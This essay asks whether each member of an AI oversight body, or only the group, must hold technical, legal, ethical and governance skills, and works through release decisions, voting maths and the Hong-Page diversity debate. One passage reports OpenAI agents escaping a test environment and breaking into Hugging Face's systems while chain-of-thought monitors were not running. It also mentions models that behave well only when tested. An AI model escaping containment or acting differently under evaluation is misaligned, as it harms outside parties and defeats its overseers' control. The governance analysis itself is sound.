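# Must every member of an AI oversight body hold every skill, or only the group?

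## What AI oversight bodies do and which skills the work takes

An AI oversight body is a board, committee, trust or panel that reviews the work of AI developers, advises on it or makes decisions about it. The bodies discussed here deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American legislators use the term similarly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the models covered by the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, as the largest and most capable systems.

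Overseeing AI models takes technical, legal, ethical and governance skills, and few people have all four. Those who appoint an oversight body could require every member to have every skill, or they could choose members who are each strong in one or two and together cover all four. They could also require every member to understand something of each subject and add specialists. Which option works best depends a good deal on the body's daily work.

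### Kinds of oversight body

A company's board of directors sets its strategy, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives. But many directors work part-time and depend on the managers they oversee for information (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). A board can assign safety oversight to a committee of a few directors, who hear briefings on test results and question management about them.

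Such committees are about to become more common. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the accord's four layers of control. The last is an independent board committee that oversees the company's internal safety team and its outside auditor. The companies aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Independence is the only quality of the committee that the briefing mentions, and it doesn't cover what members should know.

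A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property or powers for a set purpose. An AI company can give a trust or a nonprofit the power to choose its directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that a nonprofit has the sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors and can also remove them. Trustees and nonprofit board members with this power may never look at a model. They affect safety through the directors they choose, so they need to be able to tell a good security expert from one who only sounds convincing.

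A company sets up an ethics board to improve its own conduct. The board's members may be employees, who have easier access to information, or outsiders, who can object more easily. Schuett and colleagues list many possible tasks for these boards, including reviewing model releases, checking risk assessments, interpreting the company's ethics principles and hearing from whistleblowers.

Governments also appoint public expert panels, such as the European Union's Scientific Panel, to advise the officials who write or enforce AI rules. Such a panel may look at models from many developers but has no vote at any of those developers. By contrast, Crowell & Moring describe the US "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 as an interagency group under four senior officials, who coordinate federal policy and must give the president a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

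### Deciding and advising

Some oversight bodies can stop a release, while others can only recommend that someone else stop it. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, a guide for organisations that want to set up such a body, describes a range from voluntary consultation to the power to halt a product launch. A body's powers can also change. OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. By September, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* (2024), the committee had authority, along with the full board, to delay a release.

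The committee's chair later testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. According to Not For Private Gain, he added that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. These data requests matter more for the question of skills, because a member who knows which data to ask for can hold up a release without a vote.

The line between deciding and advising is blurry. Schuett and colleagues note that an outside board's "binding" decisions rest on a contract, and that a company that ignores them faces at most contractual liability. Advisers, meanwhile, can go public or resign. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools. Axon had not consulted the board about the plans, so no mix of skills among its members would have helped.

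A missing skill matters more when an oversight body has the power to make decisions. An advisory panel without a lawyer can say so and leave the legal question to others, but a committee that can halt a release must decide whether to do so. If none of its members can judge some part of the evidence, the committee will probably rely on management's reading of that part.

### One decision: may the model go out?

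Schuett and colleagues call the decision to deploy a system a decisive moment. Ideally, the company finds the ways a model could fail or help an attacker before then, and stops if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If an oversight body must approve a developer's public release of a new model, its members need to know what the model can do, whether the safeguards hold, what the law requires, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable and to whom.

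Developers find out what a model can do through evaluations, sets of tasks that measure, for example, whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. They then compare the results with thresholds they set beforehand. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, an internal advisory group separately determines who could use the model to do harm and how (the threat model), whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

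Reading the results takes at least two kinds of knowledge. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, that the testers prompted it badly, or that the model behaved well only because it was in a test, a possibility that Schuett and colleagues raise for future systems. Someone who designs evaluations can tell these apart, or at least knows which further test would help. If a model scores high on questions about dangerous viruses, it may or may not bring an attacker closer to a weapon. That depends on which steps are hard in a laboratory, and the person who built the test may not know.

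Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who can use it, monitoring what it does and protecting its files from theft. Whether a safeguard works in principle is a technical matter, but the organisation using it has to switch it on and act when it raises an alarm.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how far apart these can be. In July 2026 OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as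 it works, but has acknowledged that they did not run on the evaluations in question.

A machine-learning researcher can estimate how often such a monitor catches bad behaviour. An auditor or a risk manager is trained to ask who had the duty to turn it on, who heard about the warning in June and who could have ordered a stop. Those questions require governance skill, which means knowing how an organisation makes decisions, checks its own work and passes bad news upward. Schuett and colleagues think that most members of an ethics board will lack the expertise to review a company's risk management. The case also suggests that a body which meets only before a release may meet too late, since the damage came during testing. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's safety committee knew of the earlier failures.

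The legal question is hard to settle with a checklist because it involves a mix of promises, contracts and statutes. The White House accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring contrast it with a wave of state legislation on transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. A developer's own policies may or may not have legal force. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and according to Not For Private Gain, the company risks penalties under Californian law if it fails to follow that document. OpenAI's commitment to stop development once a model reaches a critical capability appears in its Preparedness Framework but not in the Frontier Governance Framework. An engineer on the committee could read both documents closely and still not know whether breaking that commitment would also break the law.

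Company law can matter as much as AI law. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not investors' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A director who weighed the cost of a delay against its safety benefit, as directors elsewhere routinely do, would be applying the wrong test. The rules may also change again. The FRONTIER Act would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to the office of one of its sponsors, but Saxena reports that the bill had not yet had a hearing in September 2026.

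That leaves the risk that remains after testing, safeguards and legal compliance. Schuett and colleagues define risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Take some invented figures. If a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 100{,}000 = 10 \text{ deaths per year.}$$

A product that is almost certain to kill ten people every year has the same expected death toll. Technical specialists can estimate the probability and the number of deaths, with wide margins of error. They cannot show by measurement that the two products are equally acceptable, and many people would say they are not, because only one could cause a catastrophe.

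The sum also leaves out who bears the risk. The developer and its customers get most of the benefit from a release, while an attack could harm people who never used the model or agreed to the risk. Even with legislation, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act would require an independent organisation to judge a company's safety protocols against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", a phrase quoted from the bill in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

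A moral philosopher can spot a bad argument, such as one that counts the benefits to users but leaves out the harm to bystanders, but has no better claim than anyone else to accept a danger on other people's behalf. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* gives ethical experts the fairly modest job of explaining the values at stake and helping the other members reason carefully about them. It adds citizen participants to represent the public's concerns. That division seems sensible, because skill in analysing an ethical question doesn't give someone the standing to speak for those affected.

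### Four families and the fields inside them

The release decision thus draws on four kinds of skill. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* lists the same four but calls the fourth, governance, "organizational". Each kind includes several fields, and people with the same kind of skill often cannot do each other's work.

| Family | Some of its fields | Two people who cannot replace each other |
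|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model evaluation, computer security, biosecurity, chemistry | A researcher who sees why a test score is unreliable; a virologist who sees whether the model's laboratory advice would work |
| Legal | AI safety statutes, company law, data protection, competition law | A lawyer who knows when a developer must report an incident; one who knows whose interests directors may weigh |
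| Ethical | Ethics of risk, research ethics, information ethics, social research | A philosopher who can test an argument for imposing a risk; a social scientist who knows which groups a harm would hit |
| Governance | Risk management, internal audit, incident response, board procedure | An auditor who can establish whether a control ran; a former executive who knows how warnings get lost on the way to the board |

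A body is most likely to overestimate its own expertise in the technical row. A leading specialist in machine learning may know nothing about biological weapons or about breaking into computer networks. The White House accord treats cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as separate areas to monitor, and a body whose only technical expert is a machine-learning professor may have nobody who can judge any of them. Competition law is also relevant because the accord commits developers to meet and agree common standards, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns.

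A skill area is a field of knowledge that the body's tasks require, such as model evaluation or company law. How finely to divide these areas is a matter of judgment, but two fields belong in separate areas if a person could be excellent in one and helpless in the other. A specialist is a member who can judge the evidence in an area without relying on someone else's reading of it. For example, a specialist reviewing the results of a biosecurity evaluation might notice that the questions cover only textbook facts, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could give practical help. Other members could follow this point once a specialist explained it, but they would not have found it themselves.

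The table lists sixteen fields and is far from complete. The ethics boards whose sizes Schuett and colleagues report had between 7 and 22 members, and OpenAI's safety committee had four in September 2024. To cover all sixteen fields, four people would each need to specialize in four of them on average. Schuett and colleagues also warn that few people have the relevant expertise and that even fewer of them can give the work much time.

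An oversight body whose members together have every skill may still lack one for a particular decision, because a member with a conflict of interest may have to stand aside, which is called recusal. People who know the AI industry well often have dealings with it. Not For Private Gain describes a possible conflict for two directors who recently joined OpenAI's boards, because they run companies that are OpenAI customers. Schuett and colleagues say that members with a conflict must abstain, and they expect conflicts to be a bigger problem for small boards. If the only member who can interpret the biosecurity results is recused, the others have to vote without that expertise.

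## Three standards: every member, the group, or a mixture

The every-member standard is the strictest and requires each member to be a specialist in every skill area. The group standard requires at least one specialist in each area, and the other members may know nothing about it. If only one member of a body specializes in biosecurity, the body meets the group standard in that area but not the every-member standard. The mixed standard requires every member to reach a floor in every area, meaning enough understanding to follow and question a specialist, and also requires a set number of specialists in each area.

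### The standards in symbols

Suppose a body has $n$ members and its work takes $m$ skill areas. Let $a(i,j)$ be member $i$'s level in area $j$, and let $t$ be the level at which a member counts as a specialist. The every-member standard is then

$$a(i,j) \ge t \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } j.$$

For the group standard, one member per area is enough:

$$\text{for every } j \text{ there is some } i \text{ with } a(i,j) \ge t.$$

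The mixed standard needs two more numbers: the floor $f$, which is no higher than $t$, and the number of specialists $k$, which lies between 1 and $n$. It requires

$$a(i,j) \ge f \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } j,$$

$$\text{and, for every } j, \text{ at least } k \text{ members } i \text{ with } a(i,j) \ge t.$$

Suppose a panel has three members, with skill levels from 0 to 3. A member at level 1 knows the basic terms, one at level 2 can follow and question a specialist, and one at level 3 is a specialist. So $f = 2$ and $t = 3$.

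| Member | Model evaluation | AI law | Risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Auditor | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Now suppose the researcher takes a course in AI law and the lawyer takes one in model evaluation, and each rises from level 1 to level 2 in the subject they studied.

| Standard | Before the courses | After the courses |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | Fails: six of nine levels are below 3 | Fails: six of nine levels are still below 3 |
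| Group | Passes | Passes |
| Mixed, $k = 1$ | Fails: two levels are below the floor | Passes |
| Mixed, $k = 2$ | Fails | Fails: each area is one specialist short |

The courses change the result only under the mixed standard with one specialist per area. The panel met the group standard even before the courses, when the lawyer could not have questioned the researcher's reading of a test score and the researcher could not have questioned the lawyer's reading of a statute. A requirement of two specialists per area would be hard for a panel of three to meet, since each member would have to be a specialist in two areas on average. But the panel would then still have a specialist in every area if any one member had to stand aside.

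The every-member and group standards are limiting cases of the mixed standard, so choosing a standard means choosing $f$ and $k$. Setting $f = 0$ and $k = 1$ gives the group standard, because everyone meets a floor of zero. Setting $k = n$ or raising $f$ to $t$ gives the every-member standard, because all members must then be specialists in every area.

Under the every-member standard, the number of specialist ratings required rises quickly with the number of members and the number of fields. Seven members and the sixteen fields listed earlier require $7 \times 16 = 112$ specialist ratings, or sixteen per person. The group standard requires sixteen in total. A mixed standard with $k = 2$ requires 32, between four and five per person, and the other 80 ratings need only reach the floor.

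Computer scientists study a similar problem called team formation. *Finding teams that balance expert load and task coverage* (2020) credits Lappas and colleagues with the version for networks of experts, which seeks people who together have all the skills for a task and can communicate easily. Most work on single tasks requires a team to cover every skill, according to *Forming Coordinated Teams that Balance Task Coverage and Expert Workload* (2025). This is the group standard, and it rules out any team that lacks even one skill.

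Other researchers in this field have wanted more than one expert per skill. *Towards Realistic Team Formation in Social Networks based on Densest Subgraphs* (2015) criticises the assumption that one person can meet a task's need for a skill, and argues for requiring "at least k experts". The number can differ between skills, as in an example from *Multi-skill Collaborative Teams based on Densest Subgraphs* (2011), where a project needs at least three database researchers, two theorists and one data-mining expert. An AI oversight body might likewise want three people who can judge model evaluations but only one competition lawyer.

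This literature offers less help with the floor. *Towards Realistic Team Formation* notes that the earlier methods rate each person's skill as either one or zero. That scale cannot represent a non-specialist who understands a specialist, which is the kind of member the floor is meant to produce.

### What members cannot pool

Members can pool a skill because one person can use it on behalf of the others. A lawyer can tell the panel what a statute requires, and everyone can act on the answer. Members can't pool honesty this way. If four members of a five-member panel accept favours from a developer, the fifth member's honesty doesn't make the other four votes impartial.

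The EU's securities and banking regulators make a similar distinction in draft guidelines on who may help run a bank or investment firm. ESMA and EBA (2026) define suitability to include knowledge, skills and experience, both individual and collective. Each individual must also have honesty, integrity, independence of mind and the ability to commit enough time. Every member therefore needs these qualities ($k = n$ in the notation above), whatever standard a body adopts for skills.

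ESMA and EBA require every member to have independence of mind, which they treat as a pattern of behaviour in which a member forms their own judgment, questions managers, challenges colleagues' proposals and resists groupthink. They require only some members to be free from present or recent links to the firm. A professor who has never taken money from an AI developer lacks independence of mind if they simply go along with other members, while an employee on an internal ethics board could have it despite their ties to the company.

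Time is a less clear case because members can divide some of the work. Suppose a release review takes 100 hours of reading. If one member of a five-member panel reads for 92 hours and the other four read for two hours each, the panel completes the reading, but four of its five members vote after only two hours of it. Each member therefore needs enough time to understand what they are voting on, even if a colleague has done most of the reading.

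They also need it at the right moment. ESMA and EBA want members to be able to give extra time in a crisis. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon's first ethics board had only two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. A member who was free only for scheduled meetings could hardly have given a view during the three days between OpenAI's server crash and the restart of its cyber evaluations.

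### When the best member sets the result, and when the weakest does

The right standard for skills depends on the task. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks partly by how the group's result depends on each member's performance. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes three of his types by the group's potential, which is the result if the members worked separately and someone combined their work in the best way. If $x_i$ is how well member $i$ does alone, the potential for each type is as follows.

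| Task type | Group's potential | Example from oversight work |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum, $\sum_i x_i$ | Reading a backlog of incident reports |
| Disjunctive | The best member, $\max_i x_i$ | Spotting a danger |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member, $\min_i x_i$ | Keeping a secret |

The two simpler standards match the last two types. One can rewrite the group standard as

$$\min_j \, \max_i \, a(i,j) \ge t,$$

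so that the best member in each area counts. For the every-member standard, the weakest member counts:

$$\min_j \, \min_i \, a(i,j) \ge t.$$

Both formulas take the minimum over areas, because an excellent legal review doesn't make up for a security flaw that nobody saw.

**Spotting a danger** is disjunctive, since one person who notices it is enough. Suppose a specialist has a 60% chance of noticing that a biosecurity evaluation is flawed, a non-specialist has a 5% chance, and these chances are independent. Ten non-specialists would catch the flaw with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. One specialist does better, and two reach $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$. For this task a body should find specialists, and it gains little from adding people with only slight knowledge of the subject.

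The other members still have to believe the person who noticed. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that in some disjunctive tasks everyone recognises the right answer on hearing it, and in others they don't. They describe a 1954 study in which Torrance gave a problem to US Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. One crew in ten failed to choose the right answer when the pilot, who had the highest status, knew it before the discussion, compared with a third of crews when the gunner knew it. An expert panel is probably less hierarchical than an aircrew, so the gap may be smaller there. But a flaw in an evaluation is rarely obvious even once someone points it out, and members who cannot follow the argument have little except status to go on. This is a reason to require a minimum level of skill from every member, even for a task in which the group's potential depends on its best member.

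**Voting on a release** doesn't fit neatly into any of the three types, because the skill it requires of each member depends on the voting rule. If approval must be unanimous, one member who sees a danger can stop the release, so the best member's judgment can be enough. But a safe release goes ahead only if every member recognises that it is safe, so one confused member can block it. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a voting threshold could bias a board towards inaction.

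Of Steiner's task types, majority rule is closest to the compensatory task, in which a group averages its members' judgments. Neither the best nor the weakest member decides the outcome alone. *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, explains that averaging reduces errors, so the group should do better than most of its members. This works only if the members have some idea of the answer and don't all make the same mistake.

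An invented panel of five shows how much the non-specialists matter. One specialist judges correctly 90% of the time, and the other four cannot follow the evidence and are right half the time. If all five vote independently, the probability that the majority is right is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{11}{16} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{5}{16} = 0.65.$$

The fractions are the chances that at least two, or at least three, of the four non-specialists vote correctly. The panel meets the group standard but is right far less often than its specialist would be alone. Making one of the four a second specialist raises the panel's chance of a correct decision to 80%, while giving all four enough understanding to be right 70% of the time raises it to 89%.

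A defender of the group standard could correctly reply that, on these numbers, the panel would be right 90% of the time without extra training if the other four members copied the specialist. But the specialist would then decide alone, and nobody would catch the specialist's mistakes or notice a bias towards the developer. Members also couldn't settle a decision by copying when two specialists disagree, or when the evaluation expert thinks a model is safe enough and the risk manager doesn't trust the company to run the safeguards. The case for a floor is therefore stronger for a release decision, which draws on several areas at once, than for a narrow technical question.

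The voting rule also affects whose skills count in a given decision. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a majority of those present, where four votes carry the decision if seven members attend. If a ten-member body's only security specialist is among the three absent, the members voting don't meet the group standard, even though the full body does. A body with the power to decide should apply its standard to the members who are voting.

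**Keeping a secret** is conjunctive because a leak by any one member is enough to do the damage. An oversight body may see the details of an unreleased model, the results of tests on biological weapons or the name of a whistleblower. If each member has an independent 98% chance of keeping a secret for a year, a seven-member body keeps it with probability $0.98^7$, or about 87%. For a body of 22, the size of Meta's Oversight Board in the figures that Schuett and colleagues collected, the probability falls to 64%. Because the specialists' care does not protect other members' laptops, every member needs discretion and enough security knowledge to avoid accidental leaks. The every-member standard is therefore right for these two skills.

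Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck add that a conjunctive task becomes easier if the group can divide it and match the parts to people's abilities. A body can do this by showing the most sensitive files to only a few members. With three readers, the probability in the example rises to 94%. But the other members must then vote on evidence they haven't seen, so they depend more on those three.

### Skill coverage, diversity and representation

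All three standards concern what members can judge, so a body can meet any of them with people who have led very similar lives. ESMA and EBA define diversity as differences in characteristics such as age, gender, geographical provenance and educational and professional background, large enough to allow a variety of views. Professional background overlaps with skill, but the rest of the list doesn't. For example, three men of the same age from the same university could cover evaluation, law and risk management. Diversity doesn't guarantee skill coverage either, since three virologists from three continents would cover only one field.

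Diversity can still improve the technical work. Schuett and colleagues, who list expertise and diversity as separate criteria for choosing members, expect diverse perspectives to make a board more likely to identify unprecedented risks. That seems plausible for harms that depend on how people live, such as a fraud that works only where families share one phone, but less so for a flaw in a virology test, which takes a virologist of any background to find. No single person can be diverse, so diversity can only be a standard for the group.

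Representation means that someone speaks for the people a decision affects. Sharing a characteristic with a group is not enough, since a woman on a panel doesn't speak for women unless they have some way to choose her or hold her to account. Expertise doesn't make someone a representative either, as the moral philosopher's limited part in a release decision showed. Employee representatives are a clearer case, because staff elect them. ESMA and EBA say that such members can bring practical knowledge of the firm and ensure that the board considers staff interests. But the two authorities exclude employee representatives when counting independent members, and they don't accept employee representatives of the under-represented gender as sufficient for gender balance.

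One person may therefore add to a body's skills, diversity and representation, but those who appoint members should check each separately. Representation can also conflict with independence of mind. A delegate whose organisation tells them how to vote cannot change position when a specialist presents new evidence, so a representative on an oversight body should be free to argue for a group's interests and still vote on their own judgment.

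## The argument that it is enough for the group to hold every skill

A virologist and a company lawyer each spend years learning one subject, and a body that needs both can appoint both. The case for the group standard starts from this fact. EU law takes a similar approach, requiring only one area of expertise from each expert on the Scientific Panel.

1. Overseeing frontier AI takes several specialisms.
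2. Almost nobody has them all.
3. Members can share what they know when a decision is due.
4. So a body whose members cover every area between them can do the work, and a stricter rule would only leave seats empty.

### Why members need the specialisms themselves

One could object that an oversight body can hire experts. Judges who aren't virologists can reach verdicts after hearing expert witnesses. A committee could likewise commission a report on a biosecurity evaluation and base its vote on the report.

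But someone on the committee has to choose the expert, set the question and notice if the expert answers an easier one. In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to look for flaws in an expert's evidence. A committee that hears only from the developer has no opposing side, so at least one member has to be able to look for those flaws. This reply is weaker for a body with its own specialist staff, who could do some of that checking.

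The number of specialisms a body needs also depends on its remit. A committee that reviews only how a developer protects its model files may need little expertise beyond computer security. Every member could then be a specialist in it, so the argument for dividing skills would hardly apply.

### How few people have every skill

In an invented pool of 2,000 candidates, 10% are specialists in each of four skill areas, and being a specialist in one area makes a person neither more nor less likely to be one in another. In each area, 60% of candidates, specialists included, reach the floor, again independently.

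| What each member must have | Calculation | Expected number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist level in all four areas | $2{,}000 \times 0.1^4$ | 0.2 |
| Specialist level in at least one area | $2{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9^4)$ | 688 |
| The floor in all four areas and specialist level in at least one | $2{,}000 \times (0.6^4 - 0.5^4)$ | 134 |

The last row subtracts $0.5^4$ to exclude candidates who reach the floor in all four areas but specialize in none. The 0.5 is the share of candidates who reach the floor in a given area without being specialists there.

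On these numbers, the chance that the pool contains anyone who meets the every-member standard is only 18%. A body would need 70,000 candidates to expect seven such people. With only two skill areas, though, the same pool would contain about 20 specialists in both, so the scarcity comes mostly from the number of areas.

Skills aren't independent in practice. Some go together, as when a security researcher learns to evaluate models. Suppose a specialist in one, two or three of the areas has a 30% chance of being a specialist in any other, instead of 10%. The expected number of people with all four specialisms rises from 0.2 to 5.4, still too few for a seven-member body, and the number with at least one falls to about 507. Having one skill can also make another less likely, because someone who spends years in a laboratory has less time to practise law. In the extreme case, nobody specialises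 in more than one area, so 800 people have one specialism each.

Correlation matters more for the floor. If the same 1,200 people reach it in every area, every specialist is among them, so the floor excludes none. This may be close to the truth if reaching the floor mostly takes general ability and a willingness to read outside one's field. If specialists tend to neglect other subjects, fewer than 134 people will qualify.

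Ties to AI companies shrink the pool further, probably most in model evaluation, since much of that work takes place inside the companies. Suppose 90% of the 200 evaluation specialists have disqualifying ties. Of the 20 who remain, only about four ($20 \times 0.6^3$) also reach the floor in the other three areas. The total of 688 is therefore misleading even for the group standard, because extra lawyers can't make up for the lack of an independent evaluator.

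A supporter of the every-member standard might respond by lowering the level of skill that counts as specialist until enough people pass. But then the body might have nobody who could find the flaw in a bad virology test.

### From shared knowledge to a working body

The argument depends heavily on its third premise, that members share what they know. A specialist may not realise that a fact matters to the others, or may mention it once and let it drop. Psychologists study such failures with hidden profiles, decision problems in which members can find the best answer only by combining facts that each holds alone. A body can try to prevent these failures by having each specialist report in writing before the discussion starts. But the reports help only if the other members are able to use them, and the group standard doesn't require that ability.

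The conclusion wrongly treats the every-member standard as the only rule stricter than the group standard. The mixed standard is also stricter, and in the example above it leaves 134 candidates, more than enough to fill a seven-seat body.

Supporters of the group standard can answer that a floor still excludes four-fifths of people who specialize in at least one subject. It might exclude the country's best virologist because she knows too little law. This is a good objection to testing candidates on every subject before appointment, but a much weaker one to expecting new members to learn. If members have, say, six months to reach the floor, the body can choose from all 688 specialists, or from all 20 independent evaluators, and teach them the other subjects.

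### Hong and Page's result

The argument so far is only that a group with divided skills is good enough. Some readers of *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) have gone further and concluded that a varied group beats a group of experts.

Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on their ability to solve a hard problem. All score between 60% and 90%. The organisation could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 people at random, and Hong and Page look for conditions under which the random 20 do better.

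Their simulation uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the task is to find a high value. Each problem solver is a list of three different jump lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever the new value is higher, and stops when none of the three jumps leads to a higher value. There are $12 \times 11 \times 10 = 1{,}320$ possible solvers. The members of a group work in relay, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value.

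Over 50 trials, groups of ten randomly chosen solvers scored 94.5 on average, while groups of the ten best individual solvers scored 92.6. The best solvers tended to use the same jumps, so they got stuck in the same places. They were also only slightly better than the others individually. In a typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

Hong and Page add a theorem to explain the logic. Let $X$ be a finite set of possible solutions and $V(x)$ the value of solution $x$, with a single best solution $x^*$. A solver is a function $\phi$ that takes each starting point $x$ to the point $\phi(x)$ where that solver stops. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

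- **Ability.** No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a second try by the same solver changes nothing: $V(\phi(x)) \ge V(x)$ and $\phi(\phi(x)) = \phi(x)$.
- **Difficulty.** Every solver fails from some starting point: for each $\phi$ there is an $x$ with $\phi(x) \ne x^*$.
- **Diversity.** Wherever the group stands short of the best solution, some solver will move: for each $x \ne x^*$ there is a $\phi$ with $\phi(x) \ne x$.
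- **Uniqueness.** One solver has a higher average result than any other.

Suppose we draw $N$ solvers at random, allowing repeats, and keep the best $N_1$. Under the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers $N_1 < N$ for which a separate random group of $N_1$ solvers does better than the $N_1$ best.

The proof has two parts. First, a large enough random group almost certainly contains every type of solver, so some member can always improve on the group's current solution until the group reaches $x^*$. Second, if $N$ is far larger than $N_1$, the best $N_1$ solvers are all copies of the best one. They therefore get stuck at the same points as that solver, and by the difficulty assumption there is at least one such point.

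### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the theorem. The diversity assumption guarantees that some solver will move to a different solution, but the new solution may only equal the old one in value. In her counterexample, four solutions have the values 1, 2, 2 and 3. From either solution with value 2, the solvers can only stay there or move to the other, so they never reach the solution with value 3. Adding the condition that no two solutions have the same value repairs the proof.

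Thompson argues that the repaired theorem is trivial because its assumptions already imply that everyone together always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails. She illustrates the rest of the argument with a die that has one face for each of six solvers. Fifty throws almost certainly include all six faces. Keeping the best fifty of 10,000 throws gives fifty copies of the best solver, which do no better than that solver alone. An employer with six applicants cannot hire fifty of them, so in her view the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

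She also points out that the simulation doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since all the solvers can get stuck at the same point. She doubts that diversity explains the simulation's result, because when she reran it with groups that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, they did worse than the median random group. She attributes the result to randomness, which often improves algorithms.

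Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, although he values her discussion of randomness. That seems too harsh on the counterexample, which is correct and made it necessary to add a condition to the theorem. The explanation by randomness has held up less well. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reproduced the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They then built groups without randomness to include as many different jump lengths as possible, and these beat the random groups. Hong and Page's measure did not reveal this because it also counts two lists as different when they contain the same jumps in another order.

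Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) show in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that, in nearly half of cases in the original set-up, the random group's members together had all twelve jumps. Unlike a real panel, which could not try every method there is, such a group can try every move in the model, and no group can do better by choosing moves more skilfully.

The original simulation also leaves almost no room for expertise. The values on the ring are random, so a solver who does well on one ring has no advantage on the next, and Grim and colleagues suggest calling the top scorers lucky rather than able. They made the rings smoother by giving neighbouring points similar values, so that some jumps worked well on ring after ring. Beyond a moderate degree of smoothness, groups of the best performers narrowly beat random groups. Random groups regained the lead when solvers could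 draw on a much wider range of jumps, and reducing the group size shifted the advantage towards the best performers.

In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem from assumptions that he considers more realistic and that leave out Hong and Page's clones. In his reading, Hong and Page's theorem needs a more able solver who can make progress where the others fall short. A specialist does this for a panel.

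### What survives for a panel

The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson from Hong and Page, that it isn't true by definition that the best individuals make the best team. He is right, and the point is important for an oversight body, because appointing the seven candidates most skilled in model evaluation could leave the body with no one who can interpret a statute.

But we can see that without the diversity theorem. Reijula and Kuorikoski distinguish the benefit of varied search methods from the benefit of dividing a problem into parts and giving each part to someone competent in it. The theorem concerns varied search methods, while a panel with a virologist, a lawyer and an auditor gains mainly from dividing the work.

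The result also doesn't justify appointing weaker specialists for the sake of variety. Panels are small, and skill at reading evaluations carries over from one model to the next. Both conditions favour the best performers in Grim and colleagues' simulations. A body should therefore include different specialisms and appoint the strongest person it can find in each. Variety within a specialism probably matters more for estimates than for technical problems. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), a simulation study, cites earlier research which found that diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, and ability matters more when it solves a hard technical problem. Two risk analysts with different methods could thus improve a panel's estimate of how likely an attack is, but a panel looking for a flaw in a virology test needs the best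 virologist available.

The theorem can't apply to a yes-or-no vote on a release. If one option is right and the other wrong, the difficulty assumption means that every solver who starts at the wrong option stays there, but the diversity assumption means that at least one of them leaves it, so the two assumptions can't both hold. The theorem fits the earlier stage better, when members are still improving a test plan or a set of release conditions and each can take over where a colleague got stuck. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, calls this baton-passing and thinks it is the part worth keeping, although he denies that diversity trumps ability.

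Solvers in the simulation can easily take over from one another because each can see at once whether a new position has a higher value. Hong and Page set communication problems aside when they pose the hiring question, and they warn that people with different backgrounds often have more trouble communicating and trust each other less. If an evaluator tells a panel that a test is flawed, a lawyer on the panel may have no way to tell that the correction is an improvement. Hong and Page's result therefore can't support the premise that members share what they know, because they assume it in their model.

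## Why a skill held by one member may not reach the decision

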